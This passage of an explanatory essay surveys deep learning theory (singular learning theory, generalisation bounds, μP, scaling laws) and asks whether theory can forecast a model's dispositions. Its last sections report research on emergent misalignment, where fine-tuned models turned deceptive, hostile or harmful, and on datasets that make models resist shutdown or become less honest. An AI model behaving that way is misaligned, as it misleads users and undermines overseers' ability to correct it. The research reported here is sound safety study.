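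Wang and colleagues then estimated the LLC of single attention heads in the same language model by varying one head's weights while holding the rest fixed. Heads that do different jobs had LLC curves of different shapes. They also predicted that induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on the general training text, because code repeats variable names and syntax, and that heads that had memorised phrases rare in code would have a lower one. Both predictions held.

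Two of the induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a much higher LLC on code, so Wang and colleagues inferred that it had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters. The LLC had led them to a new finding, though about a network they had already trained.

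### A general rule that did not last

Carroll and colleagues tested the trade-off between loss and complexity more directly. Their network receives up to 16 pairs of inputs and outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of eight input numbers plus noise. It has to infer the hidden weighting from the earlier pairs to predict the next output. They drew the training weightings from a fixed list and varied its length from 1 to 32,768. They also trained one network on an unlimited supply of weightings.

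Two strategies do well. Ridge regression, the general strategy, estimates the weighting from the pairs alone and works for any weighting. The specialised strategy memorises the list and judges which entries fit the pairs. It always has the lower loss when the list is finite, but as the list grows, its advantage shrinks and it has more to memorise.

The free-energy formula suggests that the course of training depends on the length of the list. With a short list, the specialised solution is both more accurate and simpler, so training should go straight to it. With a medium list, the network should approach the general solution first and switch to the specialised one later. With a long list, the general solution should last a very long time.

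Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps on each list, and the three cases appeared. With 16 to 128 entries, the network's error on new weightings fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. This error was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 entries and about step 14,700 with 128. With 362 or more entries, the networks settled on an approximation of the general solution. Those with 182 and 256 entries ended in between.

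Panwar and colleagues had already reported the rise and fall in 2024, so SLT explained it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues did predict how the loss and the LLC would behave if the explanation was right, and then measured both. The loss gap shrank as the list grew, which the mathematics of the two strategies nearly guarantees. The riskier prediction was that the specialised networks' LLC would rise with the length of the list and overtake the general solution's at about the point where the detour begins, and it did.

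But the LLC stopped rising once the list had more than 32 entries, although there was more to memorise. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned the specialised strategy incompletely. Measurement error is another possibility, because the estimates for the specialised solution come from the end of training on short lists, where the walks had settled least.

The networks that never switched are harder to reconcile with the theory. The specialised solution has the lower loss for every finite list, so a Bayesian learner would eventually adopt it. Carroll and colleagues consider whether the network was too small to memorise a long list, training was too short, networks lose the ability to reorganise late in training, or SGD differs from Bayesian learning here, but they reach no firm conclusion. Short training seems a doubtful explanation, because the networks near the threshold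 came closest to the general solution at around step 30,000, with most of the run remaining.

The simpler solution is relevant to alignment because it was the one that worked on new problems. A developer who wanted a general regression program would have done better to stop training early.

### Choosing data to get a wanted structure

Since 2025 Timaeus researchers have turned to a more practical question: if a developer changes the training data slightly, what will change inside the network? Their tool is the susceptibility, which Baker and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025. It is the rate at which some average over the posterior changes when one example gets more weight in the data. For an attention head C and a token y in the context x, the formula is

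χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only the weights in C vary, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss. The researchers sample weights near their trained values, as they do for the LLC, and record whether the loss on the token varies with φ_C. This way, they don't have to retrain the network for every possible change to the data.

Kreer and colleagues (2025) developed a related tool, Bayesian influence functions. Influence functions estimate how individual training examples affect a model's predictions, whereas susceptibilities are about its internal parts.

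Wang and Murfet run the calculation backwards in a method they call patterning. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with a row for each part of the network and a column for each example. A small change dh in the weighting of the data changes the internal averages by dμ = χ dh. To produce a desired dμ, they use the pseudo-inverse of χ to find the smallest dh that will do it. They aim to use the theory to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone retrains the network.

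In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet used the 3-million-weight language model design from the earlier studies. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. They then trained new networks in which these tokens counted for zero, one, two or four times their normal weight in the loss, with four networks for each setting. They predicted that more weight would make the circuit form earlier and less would delay or prevent it. At zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At four times the normal weight, they formed earlier, and networks often had three instead of the usual one or two.

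The prediction was made before the result, but it wasn't very bold. Most of these tokens continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text, and a network that isn't rewarded for predicting repetitions is unlikely to learn how. It is more impressive that the measurements identified the right tokens. Leaving the tokens out also had side effects, changing how the networks responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

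In a map of the original model's susceptibilities, an earlier study had found a fin-shaped group of tokens, arranged by the number of spaces before each one. Wang and Murfet also predicted that long runs of closing curly brackets in the training data would produce a second fin, and one appeared after retraining. They chose this change by looking at the map, without using the patterning equation.

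In the second experiment, a real version of the payment problem, small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Its answers on the missing sequences showed which method it used.

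Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks, some that checked nesting and others that counted parentheses. They looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution but not the other, and found two types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" sequences have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Both rules reject every sequence of either type, so the new data gave no direct evidence about which rule was right. They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

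| Training data | Expected change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on the missing sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Nesting rises | Nesting rose, counting hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Counting rises | Both fell, nesting by far the most | 0.497 |

An accuracy of 1 means a network follows the nesting rule, and 0 means it counts. Both shifts in accuracy went the way Wang and Murfet had predicted. With extra "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. But in the third row, the new data caused the shift by making nesting simpler, when they had intended it to make counting more complex. They suggest that the equation holds only for very small changes to the data and that theirs were too large.

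These are the strongest predictions SLT has made about training, and an alignment researcher would like the same control over honesty. But the method needs a lot in advance. Wang and Murfet knew both rules, had networks that followed each, and could tell them apart with a simple test. A developer worried about hidden dishonesty might have none of these. Wang and Murfet say the link between the quantities they control and safety properties needs further study.

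Scale is the other obstacle. The language model in these experiments has about 3 million weights, and susceptibilities already take a lot of compute at that size. Gordon and colleagues (2026) computed them for Pythia-14M, which has about 14 million weights. Wang and Murfet report that half of the groups of tokens they found matched features that a different interpretability method had found in the larger Pythia-70M, which is encouraging evidence that susceptibilities pick up something real. But a network with hundreds of billions of weights is roughly ten thousand times larger than Pythia-14M.

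### Developers do not train networks by Bayesian learning

The main objection to SLT as a theory of deep learning is that its theorems describe Bayesian learners, while neural networks are usually trained with SGD. A Bayesian learner weighs every region of parameter settings at once, so its belief can jump from one region to a distant one. SGD starts at a single random point and moves in small steps, so it might never come near the region the Bayesian learner would favour, or it might get stuck on the way. The n in the formula also counts independent samples from a fixed source, but researchers who apply it to SGD treat further training steps as further samples. Reinforcement learning fits this assumption even less well.

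SLT researchers acknowledge the gap between the Bayesian theory and SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that SGD does not necessarily find the weights the posterior makes most probable, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis. In his 2024 interview with Filan, Murfet said that the step from the Bayesian theory to SGD had no rigorous justification, but that one can still use the theory to guess what qualitative changes SGD will produce and then test the guess by experiment.

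The experiments give him some support. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that very small autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input, go through sudden changes under both Bayesian learning and SGD. Wang and Murfet also cite a 2021 paper by Mingard and colleagues, *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*. Wang and Murfet's own parentheses experiment is better evidence, because they chose the data with a Bayesian calculation, trained the networks in the ordinary way, and could easily have seen no effect. But SGD and the Bayesian learner seem to behave differently in the regression networks that never switched.

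Filan also pointed out that the loss of a large language model falls smoothly in training, with no sign of phase transitions. Murfet answered that structure can form in stages without showing up much in the loss, as it had in the 3-million-weight model. That is plausible, since thousands of small jumps at different times would average out to a smooth curve. But then researchers can't use the loss to confirm the theory in large models, and Murfet said it was still unclear whether phase transitions matter there.

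SLT researchers can avoid much of the dispute by claiming less. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies what it calls the "local Bayesian model" around whatever weights training has reached. It uses the posterior as a measuring instrument, and the measurements can be useful even if SGD does not behave like a Bayesian learner. These measurements could help developers monitor a training run, but developers would still need a theory of SGD to predict where the run was heading.

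Even if SGD were perfectly Bayesian, SLT would not by itself explain why very large networks generalise well, though people sometimes take it to. It does show that a Bayesian learner with a huge number of weights need not overfit, since the LLC can be far smaller than the number of weights suggests, but this doesn't mean that solutions with low LLCs are good ones. The LLC depends on the architecture. One could design a network in which some absurd function occupied a large volume of parameter space, and a Bayesian learner would favour that function just as readily.

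A full explanation would also have to show why the functions that are simple for a transformer tend to fit the world or, for alignment, to be the ones people want. In the regression networks, the simpler solution was also the general one. But in the parentheses task, most of the networks trained on the original data learned to count rather than check the nesting, which may not be what people wanted.

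## What else has deep learning theory predicted correctly?

An older body of theory failed to explain why large networks generalise well, and many researchers still judge the whole field by that failure. Theorists have since moved to narrower questions about training and answered some of them correctly, in one case well enough to save developers money.

### The guarantees that explained nothing

From the mid-1980s, theorists mostly studied generalisation through statistical learning theory. Its central results are guarantees of the following form, which hold with high probability over the random choice of n training examples:

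test error ≤ training error + penalty for complexity

The penalty shrinks as n grows and rises with the complexity of the model, which roughly means the variety of labels it could fit. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a model can fit labels chosen by coin flips. If it can fit any such labels, fitting the real ones is no evidence that it has learned anything. Most of these guarantees rely on uniform convergence, which means they hold simultaneously for every function the model could learn, so theorists don't need to know which one training will produce.

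Large networks often have more weights than training examples, which made the classical penalties far too big to be informative. Theorists hoped that ordinary training used only a small part of the networks' capacity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by assigning a random class to each training image in CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and then training standard networks on it with the usual settings.

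One of their networks, a small version of the Inception image classifier, had about 1.65 million weights. It learned the label of every training image, whether the labels were true or random, but its accuracy on new images fell from about 86 per cent with true labels to 9.8 per cent with random ones, which is no better than guessing. Training on random labels took only modestly longer. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network learned 95.2 per cent of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. The CIFAR10 networks also fitted images of pure noise.

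The two Inception networks differed only in their training labels, yet the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points for one and 90 for the other. Any bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture and the training procedure must be the same for both networks. It must therefore be at least 90 points, which makes it useless for the network that generalised. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the usual precautions against overfitting could explain the difference. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, raised test accuracy from about 86 to 89 per cent, so the network generalised well even without them.

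Theorists responded with guarantees that depended on the trained weights, such as how far the weights had moved from their starting values, so the guarantees could in principle differ between the two Inception networks. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such guarantees change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and stopped each run at the same level of fit to the training data. Test error fell as the number of examples to the power −0.43, so ten times more data cut it by almost two-thirds. The guarantees grew as the number of examples to the power 0.68, so ten times more data made them nearly five times worse. They did better when SGD used larger batches, but a theory of generalisation should not depend on batch size.

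Nagarajan and Kolter traced the trouble to uniform convergence. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell which of two 1,000-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.1, a point lay on. The network classified new points well. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label, and the network got every moved point wrong. The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan explains why in his post *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*. The network's boundary between the classes bulged around each training point, far enough to put the nearby part of the other sphere in the same class. New points rarely fell near a bulge, so the bulges caused almost no errors on them. But a uniform convergence guarantee has to hold for every function on almost every possible sample, including the moved points, so it must allow for an error of nearly 100 per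 cent.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, for a linear classifier, uniform convergence gives a vacuous bound on test error even when the bound covers only the functions that training selects, all of which have low test error. They did not rule out useful uniform convergence bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their paper won the Outstanding New Directions Paper Award at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

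Some theorists, including Andrew Gordon Wilson, still expect a statistical explanation. They argue that training is inherently biased toward simple functions that generalise well. Simon and colleagues find this plausible, but they want to know how training produces the bias.

Even a tight guarantee would have given alignment researchers little of what they want, because these results assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. The company with the payment network could have had a tight guarantee and still not known which rule its network would apply to an unsigned request for $200.

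### Five lines of evidence

Simon and colleagues give up worst-case guarantees and want to predict what typically happens in training, precisely enough for an experiment to prove the predictions wrong. They describe five lines of work that already do some of this.

**Solvable models.** A deep linear network is a stack of layers with nothing nonlinear between them. It can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, but the path of its weights during training is still nonlinear. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved that path exactly for certain inputs and starting weights. The task splits into separate patterns linking inputs to outputs, each with a strength s. In the simplest two-layer case, the amount a that the network has learned of a pattern follows

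da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each pattern stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at s. If a starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 10 is half learned at t ≈ 0.46 and one of strength 1 at t ≈ 3.45. So before training begins, a theorist can list the patterns in the order in which the network will learn them, with a time for each. Ordinary networks often learn simpler functions first too, but nobody can write the timetable for a language model.

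The other main solvable model assumes that the weights move so little in training that the network's output changes linearly with them. This lets theorists calculate the expected test error from the architecture and the data. It also leaves out most of what makes deep learning work, because the network never forms new internal features. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, comes close to meeting this assumption. If so, the calculations could apply to some of post-training.

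**Limits.** Theorists also study what happens as layers become infinitely wide, and have found that the outcome depends on how strongly one scales down the network's output. With weak scaling, the network is "lazy", meaning its loss falls but its internal features hardly change. With stronger scaling, it is "rich", and its features adapt to the data.

Chizat and colleagues (2019) showed that the same happens in finite networks. Simon and colleagues repeated one of their experiments, in which a network of 200 units learns to copy a network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the units rotate to line up with the three directions they are copying. With a multiplier of 30 they barely move, though the loss still drops. A number that the developer sets before training therefore predicts something about the inside of the trained network that could not be inferred from the loss. The prediction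 is very coarse and does not specify which features a rich network will learn.

The best-known simple laws of deep learning are scaling laws, the regular curves that loss follows as developers scale up training. Another law concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. On a bowl-shaped loss with sharpness s, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so one would expect training to diverge. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the sharpness of real networks rises to about 2/η and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness should level off near 200.

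Theorists later worked out that it stops there because the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. By 2025 Cohen and colleagues could closely predict how the weights change during training. Theorists haven't explained why sharpness rises, except in simple models. The law also applies to training that uses the full dataset at every step, not to SGD.

**Training settings.** Developers often have to change the batch size. With SGD, they can double the batch size and the learning rate, halve the number of steps, and get nearly the same training run. Theorists derived this rule by treating SGD as a continuous random process. In 2022 Malladi and colleagues extended the argument to optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. For these optimisers, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs only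 twice the learning rate. The scaling rule μP also belongs to this line of work.

**Universal behaviour.** Networks with different designs often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Theorists have accurately predicted the behaviour of such models by assuming that they are biased toward local structure and adapt to the geometry of the image. Language and vision models also seem to develop more similar internal representations as they improve, though a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues found that this depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Researchers discovered the similarity between models before theorists tried to explain it, unlike the timetable for linear networks, which theorists predicted in advance.

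### A learning rate that carries over

The strongest argument for theory is μP. The learning rate is among the most important settings in a training run, but developers cannot try dozens of values on a model that costs millions to train. Under the usual scaling, a value tuned on a small model does not carry over to a larger one, because the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider.

In a network of width n, each hidden layer has n units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so it moves by something like nη. Doubling the width without changing η doubles the effect of each step, and at some width training becomes unstable. The learning rate for hidden layers should therefore be proportional to 1/n.

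The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of n numbers, looks up one row of a table without adding anything up, so a step moves each number by about η at any width. In a wide network, a learning rate low enough for the hidden layers is therefore too low for the embedding layer. This is why wide models under the usual scaling can do worse than they should even after careful tuning.

The same problem appears with SGD. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others, uses a tiny network with one input and one output to show it. The network multiplies its input x by U, a list of n weights, and then by V, another list of n weights, so its output is (V·U)x. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the output becomes

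(V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

where θ depends on the example and the loss. Under the usual starting values, U·U is about n. In a network 1,000 units wide, one step therefore moves the output by about 1,000θ times the input. Under μP the entries of V start smaller, V learns n times more slowly and U learns n times faster. The two middle terms then come to about θ each at any width.

For a transformer trained with Adam, the full rule differs from the usual scaling in four ways. The table shows what happens when a developer makes the network r times wider and keeps the number of attention heads the same.

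| Setting | Usual scaling | μP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate, embeddings | Same | Same |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | Same | Divided by r |
| Learning rate, output weights | Same | Divided by r |
| Starting variance, output weights | Divided by r | Divided by r² |
| Divisor in the attention scores | Grows as √r | Grows as r |

Yang, Hu and their co-authors first tested μP on small image classifiers. Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192, and the narrowest network's best value gave very poor results on the widest. Under μP, the best value for a network 128 units wide was also the best at 8,192. They then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times larger. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size,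 and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the pretraining run. BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, also beat its published results when trained with settings tuned on a model with 13 million. That tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

Published results are a lenient standard because other teams may have tuned their models less carefully. *Tensor Programs V* itself warns about this problem in comparisons across the field. Developers still find the best learning rate for the small model by trial and error, and the theory only predicts how to adjust it for the large one. The theory does not cover settings such as weight decay, and it may not carry over to other data or to fine-tuning on small datasets.

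### Why μP works is less clear than that it works

The mathematics behind μP describes a network whose width goes to infinity while the number of training steps and the amount of data stay fixed. In real training runs, the number of steps far exceeds the network's width, and developers usually train larger networks on more data. The derivation also assumes that weight changes line up fully with the values they act on, which they don't in practice. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) investigates why μP works anyway.

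They counted four differences between μP and the usual scaling, after allowing for a common reduction in the learning rate with width, and tested all 16 combinations. Almost all of the benefit came from the faster learning rate for the embedding layer. When they made only that change to the usual scaling, learning rates carried over about as well as under μP. When they slowed the embedding layer in a μP network, the instabilities returned. So the theory gave developers correct scaling rules, although most of them seem to matter little with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

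Other researchers have found that the rule has conditions. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports recent evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training and that developers have to adjust weight decay to make it last. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes extensive tests in which Lingle confirmed the method but found it sensitive to architectural details. Each new design may also need a new derivation, and Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such derivations challenging in *GQA-μP*. They had to work one out for grouped-query attention, in which attention heads share some of their weights. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou's formal proof that settings transfer across widths was the first, but it covers only linear networks.

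It is not publicly clear whether the companies that train frontier models use μP. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI co-authored *Tensor Programs V*, according to the references in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), so OpenAI at least has first-hand knowledge of the method. There is direct evidence of its use outside the largest companies. *Summer-22B* (2026) describes a video model whose developers used μP to carry settings from 30 million weights to 1 billion and from 1,000 training steps to 100,000, with little adjustment. *GQA-μP* has two co-authors at Cerebras, which makes AI chips. Kalra and Barkeshli describe a common alternative, in which developers measure the best learning rate at several sizes, fit a curve and extend it. This needs no theory, but the measurements take a lot of compute, and the curve may fail outside the measured range.

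### Curves that forecast loss

Scaling laws are the other strong case, and here developers have the curve without the theory. A common form is

L = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss on new text, C is the computing power and L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. Developers estimate L∞, A and α from a series of small models and extend the curve to the size they want. If α were 0.1, ten times more computing power would cut the removable part of the loss by about a fifth, and it would take a thousand times more to halve it. Curves of the same kind hold for the amount of data and the size of the network. Simon and colleagues stress how surprising this is. A quantity that could have depended on everything in the training recipe follows a simple curve in three variables, provided the type of architecture stays the same.

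This is a forecast, since developers can write the number down before the large run begins, but it comes from measurements of other models. Developers have to measure α because no theory can derive it for realistic networks. Theorists have proposed several sources for it, including the number of independent ways in which the data vary, the way networks pack many features into limited space, and an uneven spread of easy and hard tasks. Recent studies suggest that the architecture and the optimiser also affect it. In solvable models, theorists can calculate α from the data, and Simon and colleagues list doing the same for real models as one of their ten open problems.

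Developers cannot tell from a fitted scaling curve where it will stop holding or what they would have to change to get a steeper one. The exponents in μP are whole numbers or simple fractions because they come from counting how many terms a layer adds up. Measured scaling exponents are not simple fractions, which suggests that they depend on the structure of human language and other data. Theorists have the fewest tools for analyzing that structure.

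### A critic changes his mind, partly

Chan, whose post explains the sphere experiment, found the case made by Simon and colleagues weaker than their title suggests. He argued that research in learning mechanics had mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. He accepted μP as the notable exception, but added that one could find its rules by experiment or from a toy model. The short argument about adding up n inputs supports that point. Engineers had told him that the academic theories were of no practical use for large language models. He also thought the programme too modest, because its supporters do not hope to understand the algorithms inside any particular network or to audit one.

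Within days he partly withdrew this. He had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant person, Yang. When he reread the literature, he learned that it grew out of earlier research, much of it at Google Brain, on how signals pass through very wide networks with random weights. A second group of theorists had separately worked out how wide two-layer networks learn features. Both groups called their approach mean-field theory, which is partly why he had missed the connection. He now saw a research tradition that had built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed, and he said he would start recommending it to mathematically minded newcomers.

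He still thinks the 2016 and 2019 results count heavily against the older approach to generalisation, and that the mean-field work does not resolve the questions they raised. He also doubted that μP has much to do with safety. He changed his mind about whether theorists can make progress, but kept most of his doubts about explaining what large models learn.

One commenter on Chan's review argued that deep learning theory is already sophisticated, so its failure to connect with frontier models is evidence that theorists have been studying the wrong thing. In the commenter's view, a language model's capabilities must reflect structure shared between its training text and its later tasks, and nobody has a good theory of that structure. Chan replied that a theory of data might prove just as useless in practice, and that generalisation also depends on the learner. Simon and colleagues think both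 theories are necessary.

Experiments suggest that how a network generalises depends on both the learner and the training data. Zhang and colleagues kept the network and training procedure the same and changed only the labels. The networks generalised when trained on true labels but only guessed when trained on random ones, so a theory of the learner alone cannot be enough. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on new images, so the training data alone did not determine their behaviour either. Random labels are an extreme case because they leave nothing to generalise from, and networks trained on real data tend to agree more.

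The table sorts quantities by how well theorists can forecast them. "Predicted" means someone derived the answer from the setup, and "fitted" means developers extend a curve or copy a value from smaller runs.

| Quantity | Status | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order in which a deep linear network learns patterns | Predicted | Applies exactly only to simplified networks |
| How the best learning rate changes with width | Predicted | The derivation's assumptions fail in real runs |
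| Level at which sharpness stops rising | Predicted | Full-dataset training |
| Best learning rate for the small model | Fitted | Developers search for it by trial |
| Loss of a larger model of the same type | Fitted | No warning of where the curve ends |
| Exponent of a scaling law | Unexplained | Derived only in solvable models |
| Why large networks generalise to similar data | Unexplained | Most guarantees are too loose |
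| Which features a large model learns | Unexplained | Theory predicts only whether features change |

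## Can theory predict what a model will value and do?

Theorists and developers can forecast loss, good learning rates and the sharpness at which training settles. These quantities describe a network or its training as a whole, but alignment researchers want to know which dispositions a training run will produce. No one has yet used theory to forecast a disposition from a run's setup. Researchers have recently begun to forecast some dispositions before fine-tuning, with moderate success, but they rely on measurements and past examples.

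### Why a good loss forecast leaves the disposition open

Suppose two language models make identical predictions except at one token in a million. At those tokens, one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.005. Their losses there differ by ln 100, or about 4.6, so their average losses differ by less than 0.000005. No scaling law predicts loss accurately enough to distinguish the two models, yet the tokens where they differ could be the ones in stories about what a machine does when nobody is watching it.

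Training can still respond to a difference that a forecaster can't detect. Over a trillion tokens, the gap adds up to about 4.6 million in the exponent of the Bayesian formula, so an idealised learner would strongly favour the model with the lower loss. If the two models differ only in situations that never occur in the data, as with the payment network, even a perfect loss forecast can't be used to predict which one training will produce.

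Loss does carry some information about dispositions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad advice in narrow fields, then asked them unrelated questions. In most cases, models with lower final training loss gave more harmful answers. A loss forecast would therefore help someone estimate how far a dataset will shift a model's behavior, if they already knew the direction of the shift.

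Forecasts of averages are also less accurate for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that shapes behaviour most directly. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs, showed forecasters the settings and first 20 per cent of each run, and asked them to predict the rest. A score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it was perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, barely above the 0.62 of a curve-fitting method that used no information about the experiment beyond the curve itself. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best scores were 0.43 for a language model and 0.13 for curve fitting. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Even so, reward is much easier to forecast than honesty, because it is a single number that developers log during training.

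### Insecure code and broadly harmful models

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with unrequested security holes. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile preferences on subjects unrelated to code, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

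Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and the misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The model learned to write the same insecure code with or without the course framing, so a forecast of how well it would learn the task could easily have been the same for both, but it became broadly harmful only without the framing.

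Later teams found the effect in many models and with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes in art and music. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reported a broad misalignment rate of 27.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and Weckauff's team trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, and so did the most upvoted ones, though less. A model can therefore become broadly misaligned from data that no one would call bad.

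The discoverers of emergent misalignment found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Experts also do not seem to predict such effects reliably when asked. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, assembled 6,575 small datasets that each shift at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. In one, the examples are everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, but a model trained on them responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

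Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers 64 of these datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Because most datasets affect several behaviours, a random guess would be right half the time. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63 per cent of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86 per cent, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. If only the behaviour that each dataset was meant to produce counts as correct, the researchers were right in 21 per cent of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

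The datasets came from a search for surprising side effects, so experts would probably predict the effects of ordinary training data better. But developers of frontier models have missed side effects too. Anthropic learned only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach the model business skills had made it less honest, and used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

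### Explanations that came afterwards

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broader misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing explanations. The first is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model had already learned from its pretraining text. The second is that the effect comes from the intention or context that the data imply, which fits the security-course control. The third is that the effect comes from the training process itself.

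Anna Soligo and colleagues gave the leading version of the training-process account in 2026. They compared a solution that is harmful only in the narrow domain with one that is harmful everywhere. The broad solution was more stable, reached a lower loss and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. This resembles the trade-off in singular learning theory, where a learner favours the solution that leaves its weights more room to vary. Zhang and colleagues, who had studied the link with loss, looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None produced a clearly better-behaved model at a similar loss.

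The explanation accounts for the effect but would have been hard to use to predict it. Someone would have had to think of both solutions and find a model that followed each before comparing them, and the same difficulty limits the local learning coefficient. The explanation would also have to show why the format of the data matters so much. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice or as code, and the code version produced on average 52.5 per cent less misalignment. A developer who knows only that the broad solution is simpler cannot tell which of these two datasets is more dangerous.

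The persona account has more direct experimental support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that exist before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent. Removing them from the weight updates instead of the activations made almost no difference.

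Li and colleagues doubt that there is one such cause. When they extracted a "misalignment direction" from models fine-tuned on different datasets, the directions for medical and financial advice were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of about zero, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. They also found that a model told to act evil does so on all kinds of prompts, while a fine-tuned model's behaviour varies from prompt to prompt. The two teams used different methods to find their directions, so both could be partly right, but a theory that assumed a single "evil" setting would have been wrong about the insecure-code case.

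If personas come from pretraining, developers can influence them there. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the idea that models learn to misbehave from the many texts in which AI systems misbehave. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-weight models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding documents about aligned behaviour cut misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, and part of the difference survived post-training. This is the clearest success for a prediction about dispositions in pretraining, because the idea came before the experiment and the effect was in the predicted direction. The idea would count as theory under the *Science of Deep Learning* agenda, which accepts verbal rules, but nobody could have calculated the 9 per cent in advance.

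### A trait that travels through numbers

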